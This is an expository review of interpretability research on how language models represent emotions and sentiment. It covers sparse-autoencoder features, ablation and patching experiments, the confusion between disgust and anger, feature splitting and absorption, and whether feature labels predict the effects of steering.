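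The flip rate was highest for fear, followed by joy, and lowest for disgust, followed by surprise. Shu, Singh and ElSherief suggest that a model's answer of "disgust" depends less on any one set of features and may reach the output by several routes. The low rate for disgust may also simply reflect which texts were tested. The test only includes texts that the model classified correctly, and the model often gets disgust wrong. If it answers "disgust" only in the clearest cases, those answers will be harder to flip.

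### Transplanting the features

Patching tests whether the features are sufficient to produce an answer that the model would not otherwise give for a text. The researchers patched the fear features from a text about fear into one about, say, sadness, and counted how often the model's answer changed to "fear".

As with ablation, the effect generally grew in later layers. Fear features worked best, followed by sadness features. Disgust features worked least well and often changed the answer to "anger" instead.

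The patch presumably gave the model activations that occur on real disgust texts, so an unnaturally strong intervention can't explain the wrong answer. If a feature strengthens both "anger" and "disgust", and "anger" was already slightly ahead, adding the feature could make "anger" the top answer. The patch also left most of the receiving text's own emotion features in place, so the disgust features had to outweigh them.

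Removing the joy features flipped the model's answer more often than removing those of any other emotion except fear, but transplanting them into another text worked less well than for any other emotion except disgust. One possible reason is that joy is the only clearly positive emotion of the six. To change the model's answer for an account of a funeral to "joy", the transplanted features have to overcome everything negative in the account, whereas changing it to "fear" only requires a shift from one negative emotion to another.

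A successful patch does not show that the model normally relies on the patched features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats assuming otherwise as a common error. Other features might have produced the same answer, and the model might have given that answer without the patched ones. Using both removal and patching, as Shu, Singh and ElSherief did, supports a claim about mechanism better than either test alone. Their two tests agree most clearly on fear.

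### How the effect passes from layer to layer

A third experiment tested whether an emotion's selected features in one layer act through the next selected set in a later layer. The researchers compared four runs, leaving the model unchanged in the first. In the second, they ablated the earlier set, which also weakened the later one. In the third, they ablated only the later set. In the fourth, they ablated the earlier set but restored the later one to its normal values.

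The recovery is the share of the logit lost to the earlier ablation that comes back with the next set restored:

recovery = (restored − ablated) / (normal − ablated)

Suppose the logit for "fear" is normally 10 and falls to 9 when the researchers ablate the earlier features. If restoring the next set raises it to 9.8, the recovery is (9.8 − 9) / (10 − 9), or 80%. So 80% of the earlier features' effect on "fear" passes through the next set, and the remaining 20% reaches the logit through other paths.

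Across the seven models, average recovery ranged from 73% to 105% for fear and from 51% to 75% for disgust. Recovery can exceed 100% if the ablated features also lowered the "fear" logit by another route. Restoring only the route that raises the logit then leaves it higher than normal.

The low figures for disgust fit the idea that its signal is spread across more features. They could also mean that the selection procedure missed some disgust features. The procedure kept only the smallest set of features that produced most of the effect, and this cutoff will leave out more of the signal for an emotion that has many weak features.

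### Why models miss disgust and surprise

Shu, Singh and ElSherief argue that these differences explain why some emotions are harder for models to recognize. They measure recognition with F1, a score from 0 to 1. For disgust, F1 combines the share of disgust texts that a model identifies with the share of its "disgust" answers that are correct.

| Emotion | Selected features | F1 | Answers lost when removed | Success when transplanted | Mean recovery |
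|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Few, strong | 0.7 to 0.8 | Most | Highest | 91% |
| Joy | Many, weak | About 0.8 | Second most | Second lowest | 80% |
| Sadness | Many, weak | About 0.7 | In between | Second highest | 76% |
| Anger | Few, strong | 0.59 | In between | In between | 80% |
| Disgust | Many, weak | 0.42 | Fewest | Lowest | 65% |
| Surprise | Few, strong | 0.32 | Second fewest | In between | 77% |

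The number of features an emotion has is a poor guide to how well models recognize it. Fear and surprise both have a few strong features, but models recognize fear well and surprise worst of all. Joy and disgust both have many weak features, yet the F1 for joy is about twice that for disgust.

Overlap between emotions explains the errors better. Across the seven models, the selected features for disgust overlapped most with those for anger, and the two sets tended to be active on the same texts. The overlap was larger in Gemma 2 2B and smaller in the 12B Gemma 3 models. Surprise features were similarly related to joy features. But overlap can't fully explain the errors either, because it is mutual, while the errors run in one direction. Models recognize joy well despite its overlap with surprise. Some further imbalance must favor "joy" over "surprise" and "anger" over "disgust" when the features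 for both are active.

Two of the four datasets, ISEAR and enISEAR, have no surprise category, so every surprise text comes from the other two. Some of the features selected for surprise may therefore reflect differences between the datasets rather than surprise.

### People also confuse disgust with anger

The confusion may come from the texts. Troiano and colleagues showed each English description, without its emotion word, to five new participants and asked which of seven emotions the writer had most likely felt. At least three of the five chose correctly for 124 of the 143 fear descriptions, but for only 84 of the 143 disgust descriptions. Participants often mistook disgust for anger.

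In the German half of their study, readers had much less trouble, and a majority recognized 130 of the 143 disgust descriptions. Troiano and colleagues found that the German writers mostly described physical revulsion, whereas the English writers also used "disgust" for behavior they found offensive. This may explain why the English readers had more trouble, since someone who feels disgust at a colleague's cruelty is probably angry about it too.

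Readers of tweets mixed disgust and anger even more. In *Annotation, Modelling and Analysis of Fine-Grained Emotions*, Schuff, Barnes and colleagues (2017) asked six people to mark every emotion they saw in 4,868 tweets on controversial topics. At least one person saw disgust in 2,183 of the tweets, and in 1,983 of those (91%), at least one person also saw anger. Anger was common in the whole collection, with at least one mark for it in 60% of the tweets. But even when an emotion counts only if a majority saw it, 76% of the disgust tweets were also angry, compared with 29% of all the tweets.

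Shu, Singh and ElSherief acknowledge that anger and disgust overlap in people. This overlap limits what their mechanistic explanation can show. If a text expresses both emotions, a model that activates both sets of features has identified the emotions correctly, and its answer of "anger" is wrong only because the dataset allows a single label. The overlapping features would then explain how the model arrives at its answer, but the text would be hard to classify because it is ambiguous.

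The German descriptions could be used to test this, since they are public and human readers found the disgust in them much clearer. If the same models separated disgust from anger on those texts, with less overlap between the active features, the confusion would have more to do with English usage than with a weak representation of disgust. If the features still fired together on descriptions of rotten food, the confusion would come from the models.

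### Repairing recognition by rescaling features

If disgust features are too weak, strengthening them should improve recognition of disgust. The researchers chose some disgust features by hand and multiplied their activations by up to 16. The F1 score for disgust rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, with little gain beyond a multiplier of 8, and the scores for most other emotions hardly changed. Amplifying surprise features in the same way made recognition worse for nearly all the emotions.

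The researchers then learned one multiplier for each selected feature from labeled training texts, without changing the model's weights. Most multipliers stayed near 1, but those for disgust features were noticeably higher. They compared the result with the unaltered models and with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the six emotions. The researchers did not use the EmoEvent and XED datasets for training.

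| Measure | Unaltered | Few-shot prompt | Rescaled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, main data | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Disgust F1, main data | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Surprise F1, main data | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1, EmoEvent | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Macro-F1, XED | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Disgust improved in all seven models. The average score on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 0.74. This is less impressive than it sounds, because multiplying an inactive feature has no effect.

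The gain for disgust shows that the models contained information about disgust that they weren't using well, but it doesn't show that SAE features are the best way to get at it. In the same study, emotion vectors did better than the rescaled features on EmoEvent in five of the seven models.

Few-shot prompting is also a weak baseline, since a handful of examples gives a model less information about the datasets' labels than a training set can. A more demanding comparison would use the same training texts to learn six biases, one added to the logit of each answer word. If a model outputs "anger" too often and "disgust" too rarely, these biases might fix much of the problem without changing any emotion feature.

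Rescaling had mixed effects when scores were averaged over three other wordings of the question. It raised macro-F1 from 0.62 to 0.67 in Llama, made almost no difference in the base version of Gemma 3 12B (0.67 to 0.68), and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 in the instruction-tuned version. Disgust scores improved in all three models, but anger scores got worse. In the base Gemma model, for example, disgust rose from 0.59 to 0.70 while anger fell from 0.66 to 0.54. With these prompts, the multipliers seem to have moved doubtful cases from one label to the other.

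The same unaltered base model scored 0.47 for disgust with the original question and 0.59 with the new wordings, so part of its weakness on disgust came from the original question's wording.

### Representing fear or writing "fear"

All these experiments measure the model's choice among six words, whereas in Presa and Oliveira's steering tests a jury judged whole scenes. Relying on that choice also raises a more basic doubt about what the features are.

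A feature near the output that only raises the logit of "fear" once the model has settled on that answer would pass every stage of the selection and both causal tests, even if it never fired when the model read a frightening story for a task other than naming the emotion. It would be active at the end of most frightening texts. Ablating it would lower the correct logit and leave the other five unchanged, so it would have low entropy. Ablation would also often change the answer, and copying the feature into another text would often produce "fear".

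Features like this are probably common in late layers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 16,000-feature SAEs from Gemma Scope. In early layers, features tended to promote the same tokens they fired on. In about the last third of the layers, that match almost disappeared, and the features instead strongly affected the probability of the tokens they promoted. The emotion features of Shu, Singh and ElSherief have their largest effects in the same part of the network.

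This makes the objection plausible but doesn't prove it, because Arad and colleagues compared individual tokens. A feature that fires on the colon after a frightening story would look unrelated to its input by their measure, even if it depended on everything in the story.

The earlier version of the emotion study lists features that affected the answers of Gemma 2 2B, along with descriptions of the text on which they fire. Many of the descriptions fit the emotion, including several for fear and anxiety between layers 18 and 25, but others don't. For example, a feature for "concerns related to legal and regulatory issues" affected "fear", and one for punctuation and formatting affected "anger". Either the mismatched descriptions are wrong or these features influence the choice of word for reasons that have little to do with emotion.

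Shu, Singh and ElSherief also tested whether the features depend on telltale phrases, by removing from the texts one- and two-word phrases that correlated with the emotion labels. This lowered the unaltered models' macro-F1 to 0.54, but rescaling still raised it to 0.65.

So the improvement doesn't depend on a short list of giveaway words, and the models must be using other information, such as longer descriptions of what happened. But the control changes only the text the model reads. The model still has to answer with one of the same six words, so a feature that only makes it output "fear" would be just as useful as before. The control also doesn't separate an emotion from the kind of event that usually causes it, since an account of a plane suddenly dropping is still about danger after the obvious phrases are removed.

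The best sign that some of the features do more than produce the answer comes from the earlier version of the paper, in which the researchers traced how Gemma 2 2B handled a description of a plane in heavy turbulence. A feature for stunts and action sequences at layer 16 strongly influenced one for evacuations and emergencies at layer 17, which in turn influenced a fear feature at layer 18. Layer 18 is seven layers before the last one, and the chain looks like the model inferring from an event what someone would feel. This is only one example, though, and the prompt already required the model to name an emotion.

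Changing the answer format would be a more direct test. The researchers could have the model answer with a letter, such as A for fear and B for joy, and shuffle the letters between texts. If the features represent fear, ablating them should still make the model choose the wrong letter, but if they only make it output the word "fear", its answers should hardly change. The researchers could also ask an unrelated question about the same texts, such as where the event took place, and check whether the fear features still fire.

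## How finely features divide emotion and sentiment

The researchers chose the six emotion words in the last section, and a model may divide emotion differently. Its divisions could be coarser, such as a single scale from negative to positive, or finer, such as separate features for grief after a death and for loneliness.

### One direction for sentiment

The classic evidence for a single scale comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a template review ("I thought this movie was…") with positive or negative adjectives. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and used five methods, none involving an SAE, to find the direction that best separates the two groups. The simplest method subtracts one group's average from the other's. In the first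 layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

In ordinary web text, the words at one extreme of the direction were mostly negative and those at the other mostly positive, with a wide band of neutral words in between. A word's position along the direction also depended on context. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" was negative in early layers and positive in later ones. With one of the five directions, this kind of reversal occurred in 96% of 27 examples of negation.

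Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real movie reviews, and ablating it only at commas removed 36%. The model apparently aggregates a clause's sentiment at the comma and uses it later. An SAE feature for sentiment might therefore fire strongly on punctuation, which would make it easy to mislabel.

A single direction doesn't capture all of sentiment, though. Patching the best direction reversed every answer on the template reviews but only 53.5% on the real ones. Two- and three-dimensional versions did worse on the real reviews (49.0% and 39.4%), so the templates didn't contain whatever the single direction missed.

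*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that sentiment representations depend partly on how a text uses sentiment. It compares representations of positive and negative versions of the same event, looks for a direction that all the differences share, and examines whether the rest of each difference is systematic or noise. If it is systematic, an SAE could plausibly learn several positive features, perhaps one for praise and another for good news.

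### Why an SAE needs two features for one scale

A standard SAE can't represent a signed direction with one ordinary feature, because its activations can't be negative. Suppose the sentiment direction is u, and that "wonderful" has 3 units of it and "dreadful" has −2. A feature with decoder direction u can reconstruct "wonderful" by firing at 3. For "dreadful" it would have to fire at −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The SAE needs a second feature that points the other way. For any amount of sentiment s,

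s·u = ReLU(s)·u + ReLU(−s)·(−u)

and at most one of the two features is active on any token.

The SAE could get around this by including −5u in its constant b and letting a single feature fire at s + 5, which gives 8 for "wonderful", 3 for "dreadful" and 5 for a neutral word. The reconstruction would be exact, but the feature would incur the sparsity penalty on nearly every token. Because most words are neutral, using two features incurs a much smaller total penalty.

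Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all favor sparsity and forbid negative activations. They argue that these SAEs must either split a scale such as sentiment into two features or lose one end of it. Their alternative keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. Their example feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman", which shows that the method can work for gender but not that it finds a sentiment scale.

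The words that the grief feature in Gemma 2 9B suppresses most are unrelated to happiness, so the feature seems to represent only one end of a scale, or not to be part of a scale at all.

Finding two features with opposite directions wouldn't prove that they form a scale. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that some very frequently active features, including one for the first token of a text, always seemed to have an opposite. They suspect a training failure in which the second feature cancels activations that the first should not have had. A search for opposite pairs would find these as well as any real pair for sentiment.

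Allowing negative activations doesn't solve the problem either. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with signed features on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Between 4% and 77% of the features fired often enough with both signs to measure each side, depending on the model, the location within it and the dictionary's width. But a blinded audit rarely found that the two sides had opposite meanings, so a signed feature that fires positively on sadness could fire negatively on something unrelated to happiness.

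The argument from signs implies at least two sentiment features, but there could be far more. One way to count them would be to run the template reviews through a public SAE for GPT-2 or Gemma and list every feature that separates the positive versions from the negative ones.

### Splitting sadness

Made-up numbers can illustrate feature splitting. Suppose the activations for texts about grief, loneliness and disappointment each have 4 units along a shared sadness direction and 3 units along a direction specific to that emotion. All these directions are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras each activation has length 5.

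An SAE with room for one feature will learn something close to the shared direction, and the natural label for that feature is "sadness". The SAE will reconstruct all three kinds of text as the same vector.

A wider dictionary can reconstruct the texts exactly in two ways. It could keep the sadness feature and add one feature for what is specific to each of the three emotions, so that a grief text activates the sadness feature at 4 and the grief feature at 3, for a total of 7. Or it could learn one feature per emotion, each pointing along that emotion's whole activation, so that a grief text activates a single feature at 5. The sparsity penalty favors the second solution, which has no general sadness feature.

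Each of the three features in this wider dictionary would add 4 units of the shared sadness direction when it fired at 5. A researcher who searched the dictionary for "sadness" might still conclude that the model has no concept of sadness.

### When a sadness feature misses funerals

Feature absorption leaves the general feature in the dictionary but makes it unreliable. In another invented example, a sadness feature fires on text about breakups, homesickness and failed exams but not on text about funerals, because a grief feature fires there instead.

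Call the sadness direction u and the direction specific to funerals v, both of length one and at right angles. An ordinary sad text contains u, and a funeral text contains u + v. If the two features divide the work cleanly, both fire at 1 on a funeral, for a total of 2. Now suppose the grief feature's direction also includes some sadness, so that it becomes v + δu, while the sadness feature fires at only 1 − δ on funerals. The reconstruction is still perfect:

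(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The total activation is 2 − δ, which is lowest when δ is 1 and the sadness feature doesn't fire on funerals at all. The loss for Claude 3 Sonnet also includes the length of each decoder direction, which makes the reduction smaller, but the penalty still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this result for pairs in which the narrower concept is a special case of the broader one. As long as the narrower concept sometimes occurs, more absorption lowers the sparsity loss without reducing accuracy. Training therefore rewards absorption, but the proof doesn't establish how often it affects emotion features.

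Absorption could easily mislead someone testing a sadness feature. The feature would be zero on text about a funeral, and ablating it there would change nothing, even though the model might represent the funeral as very sad. To catch the problem, a researcher would have to choose test texts based on the feature's label and include every kind of text the label should cover.

The sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet still activates on at least some text about bereavement, since one of the passages that activate it most strongly is about a woman whose husband has just died. But this feature comes from the smallest of the three dictionaries, and a sadness feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary might behave differently.

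### The search for final units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that widening a dictionary to get narrower features never reaches units that don't divide further. They use SAE stitching, which combines features from SAEs of different sizes, to show that dictionaries are incomplete. To show that features aren't atomic, they train a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They find that the features of a large SAE are often combinations of features from a smaller one.

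In the splitting example, a meta-SAE might describe the grief direction as 0.8 of sadness plus 0.6 of something specific to grief. The narrow grief feature from the wider dictionary would then be a compound, with the broad sadness feature as one of its simpler parts. But a meta-SAE has its own width and sparsity penalty, so the parts it finds may not be final units either.

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers should either look for final units by another method or choose an SAE size that suits the task. For emotion, the right size depends on the question. Someone monitoring conversations for distress would want a broad feature that also activates on mentions of funerals, while someone studying why models confuse disgust with anger would need narrower features.

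Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. A small first group of features must reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. This discourages absorption. If the first group contains the sadness feature but not the grief feature, that group's reconstruction gets worse when the sadness feature fails to activate on text about funerals. Researchers still choose the group sizes, which roughly determine how broad the first features will be.

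### Two kinds of joy, two kinds of disgust

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* provides the most direct evidence on how SAE features divide emotions. Joy, disgust and sadness each had many weak features, and Shu, Singh and ElSherief wanted to know whether these were near-copies of one another or responded to different things. For each emotion, they took the texts that a model had labeled with that emotion and grouped them by which features were active, using k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of clusters. They then read the texts with the strongest activations in each cluster.

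In some models, joy divided into social or experiential joy and joy at achievements or rewards. Disgust sometimes divided into disgust at contamination and the body and disgust at people's behavior, with finer subtypes in larger models. Sadness did not separate cleanly, and most of its clusters overlapped around loss, including bereavement, separation and absence.

The printed examples support the division of joy better in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. One Llama cluster includes a reunion after pandemic border closures, a night swim at summer camp and a visit to a grandmother by the sea. The other contains only exam results, university admissions and sports victories.

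In Gemma, the supposedly social cluster includes winning a race after weeks of training, finishing a long hike and winning a video game, which are all achievements. Six of the eight examples in the achievement cluster involve studying or teaching, so "education" would describe it about as well. A favorite team's victory is in the social cluster in Gemma but in the achievement cluster in Llama.

The disgust clusters, printed for Gemma 2 2B, have a similar problem. All eight examples in the physical cluster involve food or eating, including one about bad table manners, which is a breach of social norms. The moral cluster includes cruelty and violence, but also two cases of people spitting in public. The features might separate meals from other situations rather than physical from moral disgust. Testing the features on a text about a moldy bathroom and one about someone stealing a child's lunch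 would help distinguish these explanations.

K-means also limits what the clusters can show, because it will divide any collection of texts into two groups if set to find two, even if the texts vary smoothly. The clusters are groups of texts with similar activation patterns, so two clusters for joy don't mean that the SAE has one feature for each. The researchers chose the cluster names by reading each cluster's strongest examples, so the names may be too neat, as feature labels chosen the same way can be.

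Sadness may lack clear subtypes because of the texts. People asked to recall an event that made them sad will probably think of a death or a breakup, so there may have been few accounts of loneliness or disappointment. The dictionaries may also have been too small, with only about 16,000 or 32,000 features per layer. Shu, Singh and ElSherief did not test much wider dictionaries, which they say might capture finer concepts.

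### How many emotion features does a model have?

The same study shows how much the number of emotion features found depends on the SAE. Its average of 251 features covers eleven sets of SAEs for seven models, because the researchers tested each Gemma 3 model with two sets. Both sets have 16,000 features per layer, but the "big" set allows more features to be active at once than the "small" set.

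| Gemma 3 model | Emotion features, small / big | Fear features, small / big | Average effect of a fear feature on the "fear" logit, small / big |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 134 / 313 | 14 / 30 | 1.27 / 0.64 |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 186 / 322 | 33 / 39 | 1.00 / 0.72 |
| 12B, base | 170 / 437 | 22 / 58 | 1.10 / 0.42 |
| 12B, instruction-tuned | 161 / 518 | 20 / 103 | 2.07 / 0.20 |

The instruction-tuned 12B model has 161 emotion features with one set of SAEs and 518 with the other. Nothing about the model changed.

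The setting can also reverse comparisons between emotions. With the small setting, fear in this model has the fewest features of the six emotions and the strongest average effect, which fits the study's conclusion that fear is concentrated. With the big setting, fear has more features than anger, sadness or surprise, and the weakest average effect. The conclusion holds on average across the eleven sets, but for this model it depends on which SAEs the researchers use.

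Wieciech and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs with identical settings, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can learn substantially different features.

The number of emotion features found therefore depends on the SAE as well as the model. A claim such as "Llama has three sadness features" is incomplete without the SAE's layer, width and sparsity setting. Two models' counts are comparable only if their SAEs match closely, and even then the difference may be partly due to chance. A division of one emotion into several features is more convincing if it reappears at several widths and in SAEs trained from different initializations.

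### Counting neurons instead

Researchers choose the width of an SAE, but a finished model has a fixed set of neurons. If single neurons are mostly readable, as several papers argued in late 2026, researchers could learn something about the model by counting its sadness neurons that they can't learn by counting SAE features.

Cammarata describes something like feature splitting in the networks themselves. Among versions of an image model that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If emotion works the same way, a small language model might have a general sadness neuron where a larger one has separate neurons for grief and loneliness. The finer division would then come from the size of the model rather than from the settings of the sparse autoencoder.

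Counting neurons would still involve judgment. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% have one main function depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on funerals and weakly on farewells could be a grief neuron or a more general loss neuron.

Neurons may also be easier to compare between layers. Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, whereas researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer and then must match up the features. Their results also favor labeling neurons by what they add rather than by the texts that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, but an automated description of the texts that activate it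 omits John. A neuron that adds sadness in several unrelated situations could look as confusing from its inputs alone.

Emotion could be complicated to describe even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. Sadness could be spread out in the same way. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A complete account of one sad sentence in a large model might therefore involve a very long list of neurons.

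A few well-chosen neurons may be enough for practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Researchers could test the divisions of joy and disgust by sorting the same texts by neuron activations instead of SAE features. If texts about exam results and cup finals still separated from texts about reunions and seaside visits in Llama, the division would probably not be an artifact of the SAE. The texts could still be separating by topic, so they would also need to include lonely victories and exams passed among friends.

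## Whether a feature's label predicts what steering does

A researcher who amplifies a "sadness" feature and expects sad writing assumes that a label based on when the feature fires also describes what it does. That assumption failed for Presa and Oliveira's first boredom feature in Llama. For their "comedy" feature, the tokens it promotes were no better a guide to the effect of steering. Larger studies, few of them about emotion, help explain these failures.

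### Firing and effect depend on different weights

The encoder determines when a feature fires, but steering adds the feature's decoder direction. Training fits both to the activations at one layer, regardless of what later layers do with the result. A feature can therefore fire reliably on sad text even if adding its direction mainly makes the model's reply gentler, or does very little.

In the invented example with sadness and funerals, the two directions overlap by 0.6. The encoder's weights canceled this overlap, but steering bypasses the encoder. Adding five units along the sadness direction therefore also moves the activation 0.6 × 5 = 3 units along the funeral direction, and a later layer that projects onto the funeral direction will respond as it would to a text partly about a funeral.

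In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbors in the dictionary tend to need smaller steering coefficients. They suggest that steering such a feature also pushes the model along its neighbors' directions, which adds to the effect. Their features all concerned refusing requests. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features could raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points, but the coefficients required ranged from 2 to 10. About 24% of the steered outputs at that layer were too degraded to count. Testing every feature at one coefficient would miss some that work and produce nonsense with others.

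A feature's effect can also vary with context. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a feature can contribute coherently to the output without raising the same logits every time. For example, a sadness feature might raise the logit for "tears" in a story and for "sorry" in a reply to a user.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues used separate scores to measure what activates a feature and what the feature does. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature.

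To compute the input score, they collect 20 to 100 passages on which the feature fires strongly and find the token in each where it fires most. The score is the fraction of those tokens that are among the 20 tokens.

The output score tests whether amplifying the feature really promotes the 20 tokens. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the researchers amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

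P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. The first factor in P depends on a token's rank relative to the size of the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this factor is nearly 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, and the score is approximately the increase in the token's probability.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering strongly with this feature makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

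Most features in the sample scored near zero on at least one of the two measures. Steering with the few that scored high on both often produced words that commonly appear with the expected ones, such as "lenses" for a "contact" feature.

In the middle layers, both scores were usually low. Presa and Oliveira's Gemma features come from layer 20 of 42. But a low output score there wouldn't rule out an emotional effect, because the score covers only 20 tokens and one next-word prediction. Their Llama sadness feature works without promoting a recognizable set of words, so we could learn little about sadness from its output score, high or low.

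### Labels drawn from effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three sources: the passages on which a feature fires most, which are the usual source; the logit lens; and the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on random text.

One test of feature labels steered the model with the labeled feature and, separately, with two random ones, at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by equal amounts. A language model then read the label and the three sets of output, and picked the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, the choice was right 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating passages, 56.5% with labels based on the logit lens, and 54.9% with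 labels based on the tokens whose predictions changed under steering.

Labels from activating passages are therefore only weakly informative about what steering does. They predicted which texts activate a feature better than the other two kinds of label did, but labels that combined the sources did best on both this test and the steering test.

One of their features fires on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither fact describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An emotion feature could similarly fire on accounts of bereavement and promote words of comfort. The label "grief" would then describe when the feature fires but poorly predict what amplifying it will do.

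### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's scores on general knowledge tests stayed fairly stable at steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that range. If the factors are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the original Sonnet study, the experiment with sycophantic praise was at the edge of this range and the one with hatred was far outside it.

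Even within the range, labels did not reliably predict the effect of steering. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10%, so the label was right about the topic but misleading about the direction. Raising the same feature also increased age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it doesn't appear to fire on text about immigration. The immigration feature changed those answers by only 3.9%.

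These figures are noisy because they come from multiple-choice questions with only ten sampled answers each. The researchers also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed how it interpreted the question. Still, the results suggest that a feature's emotion label may not predict what steering with it does. Steering with a feature that fires on discussions of anger could make a model's responses angrier, make it more careful around angry people, or make it more likely to mention anger.

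### AxBench and the reply to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, so for SAEs the benchmark tests whether amplifying a feature makes the model write about what its label describes.

The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

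score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of zero. The table includes two later SAE results from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
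| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on examples | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with its published label | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, later rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 | not tested |
| SAE feature, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 | not tested |

The difference between average activations, which resembles an emotion vector, outperformed the SAE features on average. The results were closer for individual concepts, where its win rate was 58.7%, counting each tie as half a win.

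Wu and colleagues also used labeled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for directions chosen by their statistical association with a model's answers. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of a small steering push. In four sets of results, the association and the effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases.

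Arad and colleagues blame AxBench's poor SAE scores partly on the choice of features. They report a two- to threefold gain from filtering features by output score, but they are comparing their filtered scores with Wu and colleagues' original ones. The gain over their own unfiltered rerun was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The rest of the reported gain may come from different instructions or an inconsistent judge. Filtering also leaves fewer concepts to steer. In their random sample of features from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%.

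Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels as well. They took tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and looked for features that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They then discarded features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. In Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA, whose reference scores are close to 0.6. The features still scored lower than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

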